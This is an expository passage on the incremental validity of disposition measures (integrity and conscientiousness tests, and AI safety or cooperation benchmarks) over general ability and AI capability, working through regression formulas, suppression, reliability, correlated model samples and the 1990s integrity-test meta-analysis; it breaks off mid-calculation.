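# Incremental validity of disposition measures over general ability and AI capability

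## What incremental validity asks of a test

Incremental validity is how much a test improves prediction when it is added to information someone already has. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, call the idea simple and straightforward but discuss its complications at length. Often the existing information is an ability score and the new test measures disposition. Ability is what a person or an AI model can do, and disposition, which AI papers often call "propensity", is what they tend to do. Honesty, conscientiousness and willingness to cooperate are dispositions.

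Suppose an employer who hires warehouse staff already gives every applicant a short test of reasoning and vocabulary. A publisher offers the employer an honesty questionnaire, with evidence that people who score high on it later get better ratings from their supervisors. That isn't enough reason to buy it, because people who do well on the reasoning test get better ratings too. If the same people do well on both, the questionnaire may only pick out applicants the employer would have hired anyway. The employer needs to compare people of equal ability. One way is to give the questionnaire to a few hundred applicants, hire as before without looking at the answers, and check a year later whether, at each level of ability, the hires who scored higher on honesty became better employees. If they did, the questionnaire adds useful information to the reasoning test, and the employer can then decide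 whether it is worth the price.

Psychologists call the two scores predictors and the outcome the employer cares about (ratings, theft, early quitting) the criterion. The correlation between a predictor and the criterion is the validity coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard way to get one, which is to give the test, obtain an independent measure of the criterion, and compute the correlation. Assessing incremental validity means comparing how well the ability score alone predicts the criterion with how well both scores together predict it.

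A company that builds AI products can face the same choice. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Suppose a developer wants several agents to share one code base and one computing budget, and has ten candidate models. The developer already has their results on a range of benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Most of the familiar ones test knowledge, mathematics or coding. General capability is what these tests measure in common across models, and it is the AI counterpart of what psychologists call general mental ability in people.

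Suppose someone offers the developer a cooperation benchmark, which puts each model through simulated bargains and counts how often it keeps its side. The models that score highest are mostly the ones that already scored highest in mathematics. As before, whether the benchmark is worth running depends on whether, among models of similar capability, those with higher cooperation scores cause fewer conflicts once the agents are at work. This is harder for the developer to find out than for the employer, because there are far fewer models than job applicants. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which studied a developer choosing a model for an agent by its safety score, ran its benchmarks on at most 22 models.

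### Why ability is the usual baseline

The definition of incremental validity doesn't require the baseline to be ability. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) did much to establish the convention of using ability in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They reported how well each one predicted performance on the job and in training, and then paired general mental ability with each of the other 18. After that, anyone proposing a new selection test had to show what it added to an ability test.

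There were practical reasons for this. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, ability tests had a validity coefficient of 0.51 for job performance, just behind work samples, in which the applicant does part of the job, at 0.54. But a firm has to design a work sample for each job and can only give it to applicants who already know the work. A ready-made reasoning test suits nearly any vacancy, which is why a course outline of the 1998 paper lists ability tests as having the "lowest application cost". Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, have since put the validity of ability tests at 0.31 and no longer regard ability as the stand-out predictor.

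The better argument for using ability as the baseline is that ability correlates with many other tests, and any score that overlaps with it will predict some of the same outcomes. This holds even if ability isn't the best predictor. If bright applicants can guess which answers an honesty questionnaire rewards, their honesty scores will go up, and those scores will then predict whatever ability predicts, because they partly measure ability.

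Scores on different capability benchmarks overlap very heavily among AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 12 capability benchmarks to a set of chat models and found that a single dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores. The average correlation between two benchmarks was about 0.68. Desai and colleagues compared rankings of 53 models and found that a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely as two benchmarks of the same kind. So a single number for general capability can summarize much of a model's benchmark performance, and developers usually have the results needed to compute it before anyone proposes a safety test.

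But a baseline is only as good as the tests in it. Wang and colleagues built theirs from MMLU and GPQA, two question-and-answer exams of academic knowledge. Neither tests tool use or planning, which matter for an agent. A score that adds predictive power beyond those two exams might add none beyond a broader measure of capability, and Wang and colleagues say that all their adjusted results hold only for this baseline.

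### Prediction, distinctness and increment

People who promote a test of disposition tend to conflate three claims. The first is prediction, meaning that the score correlates with the outcome. The second is distinctness, meaning that the score correlates only weakly with ability. The third is increment, meaning that the score predicts the outcome beyond what ability already predicts.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Two firms with 200 employees each divide their staff into high and low scorers on an ability test and on an honesty questionnaire. In each firm, the two tests classify 180 people the same way, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Over the next year, each firm dismisses 50 people for misconduct.

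| Ability | Honesty score | Employees at each firm | Dismissed at Firm A | Dismissed at Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| High | Low | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Low | High | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 90 | 36 | 36 |

The questionnaire predicts dismissal at both firms. Firm A dismissed 13% of high honesty scorers and 37% of low scorers, while Firm B dismissed 10% and 40%. But Firm A dismissed 10% of its high-ability staff and 40% of its low-ability staff whatever their honesty score, so the questionnaire adds nothing to the prediction once the firm knows an employee's ability. At Firm B, low honesty scorers were four times as likely to be dismissed as high scorers of the same ability. The questionnaire therefore has incremental validity there, and the ability test is redundant.

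The questionnaire is no more distinct from ability at Firm B than at Firm A. A correlation of 0.8 is about as high as the one Ren and colleagues quote between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills. So a score can be nearly indistinguishable from ability and still improve on predictions made from ability alone.

The two firms differ only in what happened to the 20 employees on whom the tests disagree. In a panel of 20 AI models with the same correlation, the tests would disagree on only two.

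Clinical psychology has an example of overlapping tests that add to each other. Hunsley and Meyer describe a 1996 study by Scott Lilienfeld of two scales from the MMPI-2, a long personality inventory. The scales, Antisocial Practices and Psychopathic Deviate, have a lot of content in common. Lilienfeld gave them to several samples of undergraduates, along with other measures of psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. Antisocial Practices improved prediction beyond Psychopathic Deviate alone for most of those measures, and the reverse was true for several others.

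A score can also be distinct from ability and add nothing. An applicant's month of birth, for example, has almost no correlation with ability, but no employer should hire by it. Wang and colleagues tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. One way to score it is by specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Across 20 models, specificity had almost no relation to capability, with correlations of 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. But a model could get a perfect specificity score by labelling every record safe, so the low correlations alone don't make specificity a useful measure.

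Wang and colleagues also looked for an increment, using success at simulated retail customer-service tasks as the outcome. The capability composite correlated 0.60 with success. After they adjusted for capability, none of the three safety benchmarks that they could run on most of their models had a detectable relation to success; the largest correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.23. This is weak evidence that the safety scores add nothing, because with 19 models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. There is also little reason to expect a safety score to predict how well an agent handles a retail task, and a test that adds nothing to the prediction of one outcome may still improve the prediction of another.

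Distinctness is much the easiest of these claims to check once the scores are in, because researchers don't have to wait for an outcome. Psychologists usually check both that tests of the same thing agree closely (convergent validity) and that tests of different things agree less (discriminant validity). Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues could both work from benchmark scores alone. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes an experimental check. Researchers would instruct a model to take on a different personality and see whether its safety score changes while its MMLU score does not. If so, the safety score probably reflects something besides competence. This is a stronger test than a correlation because researchers change the disposition and observe the result, but it still leaves open whether what the score reflects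 besides competence predicts any behaviour that a developer cares about.

### Where the term comes from

The term dates from a period when psychologists were trying to agree on standards for their tests. The American Psychological Association published technical recommendations in 1954, and in 1957 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser argued that a new test for personnel decisions should improve on the best methods already available. Paul Meehl's 1959 paper *Some Ruminations on the Validation of Clinical Procedures* was concerned with patients. According to Hunsley and Meyer, Meehl wanted to know whether a better prediction also helped the person taking the test, for example by leading to a more effective treatment.

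Hunsley and Meyer credit the concept to Lee Sechrest's 1963 paper, *Incremental Validity*. Sechrest thought that predicting better than chance, a common reason for praising a test, was far too easy a standard. He argued that a test for practical use should improve on simpler and cheaper tests, and on whatever information the examiner can get easily and routinely. At the very least, that information meant a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. By that standard, the baseline should include the employer's reasoning test and a developer's capability results.

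Jerry Wiggins warned in his 1973 textbook that an increment found in one setting may not carry over to another where the outcome is more or less common, and that an increment can be real but too small to justify the cost of the test. Anne Anastasi stressed in her 1988 textbook that even a good test will add very little when the outcome is very rare. This matters for disposition measures because many of the outcomes they are supposed to predict, such as theft or sabotage, are rare.

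For a long time, few researchers studied incremental validity. When Howard Garb reviewed clinical assessment in 1984, only 32 studies met the criteria for inclusion, and many popular tests had never been evaluated for incremental validity. Personnel psychologists made the most progress. Hunsley and Meyer find this unsurprising, because employers have clear outcomes to predict and lose money when they predict them badly.

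### The jangle fallacy

Two tests with different names can measure the same thing, so a test's name doesn't show that it adds anything. Assuming that two things are different because their names differ is called the jangle fallacy. An example would be assuming that an honesty test and a reasoning test measure different things just because "honesty" and "reasoning ability" are different words. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the fallacy to a 1927 book by Truman Kelley, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. The paper traces that one to Edward Thorndike in 1904.

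Desai and colleagues found what looks like a jangle among AI benchmarks. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at reading. Across models, rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company could train a model to reason better and announce in good faith that it had become less biased. Ren and colleagues call this kind of thing safetywashing.

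The same data contain something like a jingle, where one label covers different things. Benchmarks that share the label "refusal" or "bias" often ranked models quite differently, and some pairs correlated negatively. Even a single test may cover several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined models' tendency to decline harmful requests, which sounds like a clear-cut disposition, and found that several underlying dimensions predicted the models' responses far better than one.

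A high correlation can suggest a jangle, but it can't confirm one. At Firm B the honesty questionnaire correlated 0.8 with ability, yet it was the better of the firm's two predictors. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would have discarded it as a second ability test.

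## How the increment is calculated and what distorts it

If the relationships are roughly linear, three correlations determine how much a disposition score adds to a prediction made from ability: those between ability and the outcome (r₁), between the disposition score and the outcome (r₂), and between ability and the disposition score (r₁₂).

### The formula for two predictors

The usual method is linear regression, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get a prediction. Put ability, disposition and the outcome on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the weights b₁ and b₂. The best weights leave prediction errors that correlate with neither score, because any leftover correlation would mean that different weights could predict better. That condition gives two equations:

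r₁ = b₁ + b₂r₁₂

r₂ = b₂ + b₁r₁₂

Solving them gives b₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) and b₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²). The share of the variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for, R², equals b₁r₁ + b₂r₂. Substituting the weights gives:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

With ability alone, R² is simply r₁². Subtracting that from the formula leaves the gain in R², which is the square of this quantity:

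part correlation = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / √(1 − r₁₂²)

The part correlation (also called the semipartial correlation) is the correlation between the outcome and the part of the disposition score that ability does not account for. The term r₁r₁₂ is the correlation the score would have with the outcome if it predicted the outcome only through its overlap with ability. This was true of the honesty questionnaire at Firm A. Ignoring signs, ability correlated 0.35 with dismissal and 0.80 with the questionnaire score, and the questionnaire score correlated 0.28 with dismissal, which is 0.35 × 0.80.

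Suppose that ability correlates 0.70 with an outcome and an employer can buy one of two disposition tests. The first correlates 0.60 with the outcome and 0.80 with ability. The second correlates 0.30 with the outcome and is uncorrelated with ability.

| | Test that overlaps with ability | Test unrelated to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with outcome | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with ability | 0.80 | 0 |
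| R², ability alone | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| R², ability and test | 0.494 | 0.580 |
| Part correlation | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Partial correlation | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overlapping test has twice the validity coefficient, but the unrelated test adds about 20 times as much to R². Schmidt and Hunter report a real example. Assessment centres, which put applicants through simulated work exercises, had a validity of 0.37, against 0.31 for conscientiousness tests. Adding assessment centres to an ability test raised the combined validity by 0.02, while adding conscientiousness tests raised it by 0.09. Conscientiousness was uncorrelated with ability in their data, while the formula implies a correlation of about 0.5 between assessment centre scores and ability.

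Those gains are in R, the square root of R², so readers need to check which one a study reports. The unrelated test in the table adds 0.09 to R² but only 0.06 to R. Schmidt and Hunter used R because the monetary value of a selection method rises in proportion to R.

The partial correlation in the last row removes ability from the outcome as well as from the test. It equals the part correlation divided by √(1 − r₁²), so it is always at least as large. Its square is the share of the outcome variation left unexplained by ability that the test explains. In the example, ability leaves 0.51 of the variation unexplained, and the unrelated test explains 0.09, or about 18% of what is left. Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks. They ranked the models on capability, safety score and outcome, removed from the last two whatever the capability ranking predicted, and correlated what was left.

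Some AI studies remove capability from the outcome but not from the test. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) did this with creativity tests, including the Divergent Association Task, which has a model name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The study took users' ratings of the models' creative writing and removed what MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, could predict. Scores on the task correlated 0.39 with what was left, so they explained about 15% of it. But the ratings correlated 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so capability already accounted for about three quarters of their variation, and even a perfect creativity test could have added only 0.24 to R². The task therefore added about 0.04, not the 0.15 that squaring 0.39 suggests.

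### Shared variance and suppression

Researchers usually use hierarchical regression, in which they add the predictors in steps, starting with the ones already in use, and report how much R² rises at each step. In the example of the overlapping test, ability enters first with an R² of 0.49 and the test then adds 0.004. If the test entered first, it would be credited with 0.36 and ability with only 0.13. The predictions and the total R² are the same in either order.

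The increments differ with the order of entry because the two predictors share about 0.36 of the explained variation, and whichever is entered first is credited with all of it. The three correlations don't show how to divide this shared part fairly. Entering ability first makes sense for an employer who already has the ability scores, but it doesn't show that ability produced the shared part.

A test can also improve a prediction of job performance without being correlated with performance itself. Suppose a written ability test rewards fast reading, which is useless in the job. The ability test correlates 0.50 with performance, and a reading-speed test correlates 0.50 with the ability test and 0 with performance. Using both tests raises R² from 0.25 to 0.33, because the regression gives reading speed a negative weight, which removes the part of the ability score that came from reading fast.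 Psychologists call this suppression. The reading-speed test has incremental validity in this case, even though reading slowly does not improve performance.

Suppression can make a disposition score look good when it should worry the buyer. For example, a safety score might correlate 0.40 with good behaviour across models and 0.80 with capability, while capability correlates 0.70 with good behaviour. The score adds 0.07 to R², but its part correlation is −0.27, so among equally capable models, those with higher safety scores tend to behave worse. Because the gain in R² is never negative, readers of a study that reports only the gain couldn't tell the direction of this relationship.

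A correlation can rise after adjustment without suppression, because the adjustment leaves less variation to explain and the same relation then looks stronger. In Schapiro and colleagues' data, the correlation between the Divergent Association Task and one writing benchmark rose from 0.61 to 0.68 after they removed capability from the benchmark. The benchmark correlated 0.47 with capability, so if the task were uncorrelated with capability, this adjustment would raise the correlation from 0.61 to 0.69, assuming that all the figures come from the same models.

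### Yes-or-no outcomes

For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as theft and sabotage, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the outcome happened gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. To find the increment, researchers subtract the AUROC of a model that uses only ability scores from the AUROC of a model that uses both ability and disposition scores.

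At Firm B, where honesty predicted dismissal among people of equal ability, the ability test alone has an AUROC of 0.66. Adding the honesty questionnaire raises it to 0.70, a gain of 0.04. At Firm A, the AUROC is 0.70 with or without the questionnaire.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. This makes studies easier to compare, but a score with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for every real case if the outcome is rare. An employer or developer also needs to know how many more cases the added score would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

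### Error in the ability score

The calculations so far have treated ability scores as exact measures of ability, but people guess, misread questions and have bad days. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between test takers rather than random error of this kind. Random error reduces a test's correlation with any other variable, multiplying it by the square root of the test's reliability.

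Suppose that true ability correlates 0.60 with job performance and that a firm's ability test has a reliability of 0.70. A publisher sells the firm a "disposition" test which is in fact only a second ability test, with a reliability of 0.50. The firm would see these correlations:

- ability test and performance: 0.60 × √0.70 = 0.50
- "disposition" test and performance: 0.60 × √0.50 = 0.42
- the two tests with each other: √(0.70 × 0.50) = 0.59

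The formulas then give the "disposition" test a part correlation of 0.16 and a partial correlation of 0.18. With 300 employees, these correlations would be statistically significant about nine times in ten, even though the test doesn't measure disposition.

The firm's predictions improve slightly, with R² rising from 0.25 to 0.28, because two ability tests measure ability better than one. But the publisher is wrong about where the improvement comes from, and the firm could have got the same improvement from a longer ability test.

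Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed how easily an unreliable control variable can produce a spurious increment. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths beyond heat in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

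A larger sample makes this problem worse because the leftover effect of ability is more likely to reach significance and be mistaken for an increment. When there is no real increment, a significance test at the usual 5% level should find one 5% of the time. Westfall and Yarkoni put the actual rate at 9% with 300 people, correlations of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.8. With 30,000 people it was 25%, even though they assumed weaker correlations of 0.2, and it rose to 76% when reliability was 0.4. The error rate is usually highest when reliability is between about 0.3 and 0.7. It is lower below that range because a very unreliable measure hardly correlates with anything.

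Random error is probably less of a problem for AI benchmarks, which often have hundreds of questions. Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing models' scores on random halves of each test, and got 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA. If the firm's ability test had a reliability of 0.96, the false partial correlation of 0.18 would fall to 0.03.

The bigger danger for AI studies is a capability score that is precise but too narrow. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated how well language models had mastered each of 41 skills and checked whether the estimates predicted accuracy on new questions. The average partial correlation was 0.35 after controlling for each model's overall accuracy, 0.135 after controlling for accuracy on each of five benchmarks, and 0.021 after controlling for accuracy on 38 subtasks. These were estimates of skill, not disposition, but a safety score's increment could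 also shrink as the capability controls become more detailed.

The increment also depends on the shape of the adjustment for capability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined whether models that differ more in how they generate text are less likely to fail together. A linear control for capability gave a partial correlation of −0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero, but it fitted badly because the relation with capability was curved. Allowing for a curve gave −0.14 and using ranks gave −0.15, and both intervals excluded zero. The better adjustment strengthened the result here, but a poor fit can also leave some of the effect of capability uncontrolled and create a false increment.

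### Latent-variable models

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation modelling, which estimates the increment for the underlying traits rather than the test scores. The analyst treats each question as a noisy measure of an unobserved trait (a latent variable), uses the agreement between questions to estimate the noise, and then estimates how the latent variables relate to the outcome.

The simplest version of the correction divides each correlation by the square root of the reliability of each test involved. In the example of the fake disposition test, both tests then correlate 0.60 with performance and 1.00 with each other. The part correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is appropriate because the tests measure only one trait, so there is no second trait whose increment could be estimated.

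Westfall and Yarkoni tried the method on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires, the NEO and the HEXACO, and reported how often they did 60 kinds of things. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and psychologists regard the two versions of each trait as essentially the same. In ordinary regressions, each version nevertheless seemed to improve on the other's predictions for many behaviours, but this almost never happened with structural equation models.

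The HEXACO also measures honesty-humility, which the NEO does not measure separately. This trait predicted some behaviours beyond the NEO under both methods. But for illegal drug use, it added to the prediction only if the analyst assumed reliabilities of at least 0.78 for the questionnaires' scales, and the actual estimates averaged 0.74.

The method needs a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.10 when the predictors overlap heavily. It would need about 800 people if the control were perfectly reliable, about 1,600 at a reliability of 0.8, and well into the tens of thousands at 0.4. Even a partial correlation of 0.30 would require about 180 people at a reliability of 0.8, many more than the number of models Wang and colleagues had.

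The analyst also needs several questions or tests for each trait. With only one score per trait, the best option is to assume a range of reliabilities and check whether the conclusion changes. At low assumed reliabilities, the model may not produce a usable result.

A more basic objection is that correcting for unreliability removes random error but doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* makes this point about ability tests. Researchers who call the corrected correlation the "true" relation between ability and performance are assuming that the test measures ability.

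In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) fitted latent-variable models to AI models' benchmark results from a public leaderboard. The standard kind, borrowed from research on human abilities, produced a dominant factor that seemed to reflect mostly model size. Controlling for such a factor means comparing AI models of similar size, which can still differ greatly in capability. Kearns proposes a statistical model that treats size as an influence on several separate capabilities, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an earlier method based on size and performance trends.

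### Small and related samples

Adding any new predictor, even a column of random numbers, raises a sample's R² a little. If ability explains 0.49 of the variation, random numbers add about 0.003 on average in a sample of 200 people and about 0.03 in a panel of 20 AI models. The second figure is several times the overlapping test's true increment of 0.004 in the first example. The unrelated test's gain of 0.09 would narrowly miss statistical significance in a panel of 20 models.

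Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when their first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between two safety benchmarks. Models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents were worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

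The number of models tested overstates the amount of evidence, because many models are closely related. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had models judge the prospects of 30 new ventures, and the judgements of different versions of GPT-5 correlated between 0.80 and 0.97. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

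In survey statistics, n cases with an average correlation of ρ with each other are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent cases for estimating an average. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this formula to five models that had classified the same software. Their answers correlated about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent models.

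The effective sample size for a correlation between two scores shrinks most when models from the same developer score similarly on both. For example, suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and models from the same developer correlate 0.8 on each score. The panel then provides roughly as much information as seven unrelated models (20 / (1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 7).

Researchers can check for this by leaving out one developer at a time, which moved the correlation in Wang and colleagues' panel from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. They can also resample whole developers when calculating intervals, as Wang and colleagues did.

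Linguists have the same difficulty with languages, which inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation between language families and another within them. An AI study could do the same with developers, but it would need several models from each of many developers. None of these methods accounts for the similarity that Kim and colleagues found between accurate models from different companies.

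The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated −0.64 in a selected group of 188 models and +0.50 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. They attribute the reversal to model size. Range restriction is a related problem in personnel psychology. People already hired vary less than applicants do, so correlations calculated among them come out too low.

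### When controlling for ability removes too much

Ability and disposition may overlap because one affects the other. This matters when someone takes the increment as a measure of how much the disposition affects the outcome, but not when an employer only wants better predictions.

Suppose that conscientious people study more, that studying raises their ability scores, and that ability makes them better at their jobs. If conscientiousness correlates 0.50 with ability, ability correlates 0.60 with performance, and conscientiousness affects performance only through ability, then conscientiousness will correlate 0.30 with performance, but its increment over ability will be zero. Conscientiousness still matters in this example because it produces some of the ability. Statisticians call ability a mediator here, because it carries the effect of conscientiousness to performance, and they call controlling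 for it over-control, or overadjustment.

Over-control, or wrongly adjusting for a mediator, can make an effect look smaller, but *Not always towards the null* shows by simulation that it can also exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. For example, caution might improve performance by 0.30 because cautious people learn more, and reduce it by 0.20 because they work slowly. The total effect is +0.10, but an analyst who controls for ability removes the gain from learning and gets −0.20.

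If ability is a cause of the disposition, controlling for it is usually right, but the gain in R² can still mislead. Suppose more capable models cooperate more because they can see its benefits, and only cooperation prevents conflicts. If capability correlates 0.80 with cooperation, and cooperation correlates 0.60 with the absence of conflict, then capability correlates 0.48 with the absence of conflict. In a hierarchical regression that enters capability first, capability accounts for 23% of the variance and cooperation adds 13%, even though capability prevents conflicts only by making models cooperate.

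The same three correlations can fit several of these accounts, so the data can't show which is right. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers should state and defend a causal account before choosing controls, because the wrong controls can leave an estimate more biased than no controls at all. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* also warns about colliders, variables that two others both affect. If a firm hires people who are either very able or very honest, the less able people on its staff will tend to be the honest ones, even if ability and honesty are unrelated among applicants.

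Gelman (2017), who endorsed Westfall and Yarkoni's criticism, also warns against controlling for anything the supposed cause could have changed. For an AI model, that could include its benchmark results. For example, training a model to check its work might make it both more honest about its mistakes and better at mathematics.

### What a sound test reports

A study of incremental validity should report all three correlations between disposition, ability and outcome, so that readers can calculate the increment. It should also report the direction of the effect and an interval for its size, how the researchers measured ability, how reliable each test was, and whether the increment remains with a broader ability measure and with an adjustment that allows a curved relationship between ability and outcome. If the researchers claim that the disposition affects the outcome, they also have to say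 what they think causes what.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) covers much of this for a different question, whether a model's score on a translated benchmark predicts its score on one written in the local language. It reports the gain in R² over the model's size and its score on a reading benchmark, partial correlations with intervals, and the results of leaving out each of 17 model families in turn. Two results, one for a Danish benchmark and one for an Estonian benchmark, were positive in the full panel but depended on which models it included.

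Researchers should also report which analyses they chose before seeing the results. Someone who tries several outcomes, scoring rules and control variables on 20 models is likely to find an increment somewhere. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of data collection, but they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their findings exploratory. The safest check is to fix the weights on one set of people or models and see whether the disposition score still improves predictions for a new set, preferably from different employers or developers.

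## The original case for integrity and conscientiousness scores

In the early 1990s, personnel psychologists began to argue that employers should test applicants for honesty or conscientiousness as well as ability. They had three kinds of test in mind.

### The questionnaires

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty, such as what share of employees steal from their employer, or whether a cashier who takes ten dollars from the till should lose the job. These questions are based on the idea that people who steal tend to see theft as common and excusable. Some tests also include questions about what applicants have stolen themselves. Examples of overt tests include the Reid Report, which dates from 1951, and the Stanton Survey, from 1964.

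Publishers disguise the purpose of personality-based integrity tests, which might include questions about whether applicants enjoy taking risks, lose their temper easily or got into trouble at school. The tests are meant to predict theft and other problems at work, such as absence, lateness, drug use and fighting. The Personnel Reaction Blank (1954) and Hogan's Reliability Scale (1981) are examples.

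Conscientiousness scales come from general research on personality. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: conscientiousness, agreeableness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness to experience. Conscientious people are dependable, careful and responsible, and would agree with a statement like "I finish what I start". Barrick and Mount (1991), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, pooled earlier studies of professionals, police, managers, sales staff and skilled or semi-skilled workers. Conscientiousness predicted job performance, training performance and data from personnel records in all five groups. Extraversion was a valid predictor in only two.

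### The integrity meta-analysis

In 1979, two reviewers of honesty tests could find only six studies of their validity, and a 1989 review found about 70. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) drew on far more evidence. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The three psychologists, who say they were sceptical of the tests at first, contacted the publishers of all 43 integrity tests known to be in use in the United States and went through more than 700 documents and personal communications. They collected 665 validity coefficients from over 180 sources, covering 576,464 data points. A journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, followed in 1993.

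Of these coefficients, 222 were for job performance, which most studies measured by supervisors' ratings. The other 443 were for counterproductive behaviour such as theft, absenteeism and violence. The average validity for job performance was 0.34 overall, 0.33 for overt integrity tests and 0.35 for personality-based ones.

The famous figure of 0.41 comes from 23 of the 222 coefficients, in studies that tested 6,674 applicants and compared their scores with later ratings by supervisors. Ones and colleagues preferred these studies because they most resemble how employers use the tests. Applicants also have reason to make themselves look good, so the result suggests that faking doesn't ruin the tests. But similar studies that tested current employees and collected ratings later gave an average of only 0.26.

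The average correlation in the 23 applicant studies was 0.25 before correction, and two corrections raised it to 0.41. The first was for error in supervisors' ratings. Ones and colleagues took the reliability of a rating to be 0.52, and dividing 0.25 by √0.52 gives about 0.35. The second was for range restriction, because integrity scores in validity studies had a standard deviation about 0.81 times that of applicants in general. Ones and colleagues did not correct for error in the integrity test, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

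In applicant studies that didn't rely on confessions, overt integrity tests predicted counterproductive behaviour with a validity of 0.39, and personality-based tests with a validity of 0.29. Overt tests predicted theft alone much less well, with a validity of 0.13.

Only 247 of the 665 coefficients came from published studies or reviews. Many of the others came from test publishers, who had an interest in good results. Ones and colleagues found almost no difference in validity between published and unpublished studies, with a correlation of −0.02 between publication status and validity. This is somewhat reassuring about the studies they had, but test publishers may still have withheld weak results.

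### The correlation with ability

The 1992 report had much less evidence about whether honest applicants also tend to be bright. It cited a few studies, all of which found correlations close to zero. An overt test correlated −0.02 and −0.03 with general mental ability, depending on which part of the test the researchers used. The Personnel Reaction Blank correlated −0.05 with a vocabulary test. Hogan's Reliability Scale correlated 0.07 with the quantitative part of the American military's aptitude test and −0.09 with the verbal part.

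Ones and colleagues therefore assumed a correlation of zero between integrity and ability when they calculated what an integrity test would add to an ability test. They called the size of this gain "a key unanswered question" and said they were working on a better estimate. Ones's 1993 doctoral dissertation also put the correlation with ability at zero, for both integrity and conscientiousness, and Schmidt and Hunter used that figure in 1998.

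### The 1998 calculation

When two predictors are uncorrelated, the formula for R² reduces to the sum of their squared validities. For ability and integrity, Schmidt and Hunter's figures give:

R = √(0.51² + 0.41²) = √(0.260 + 0.168) = √0.428 = 0.65

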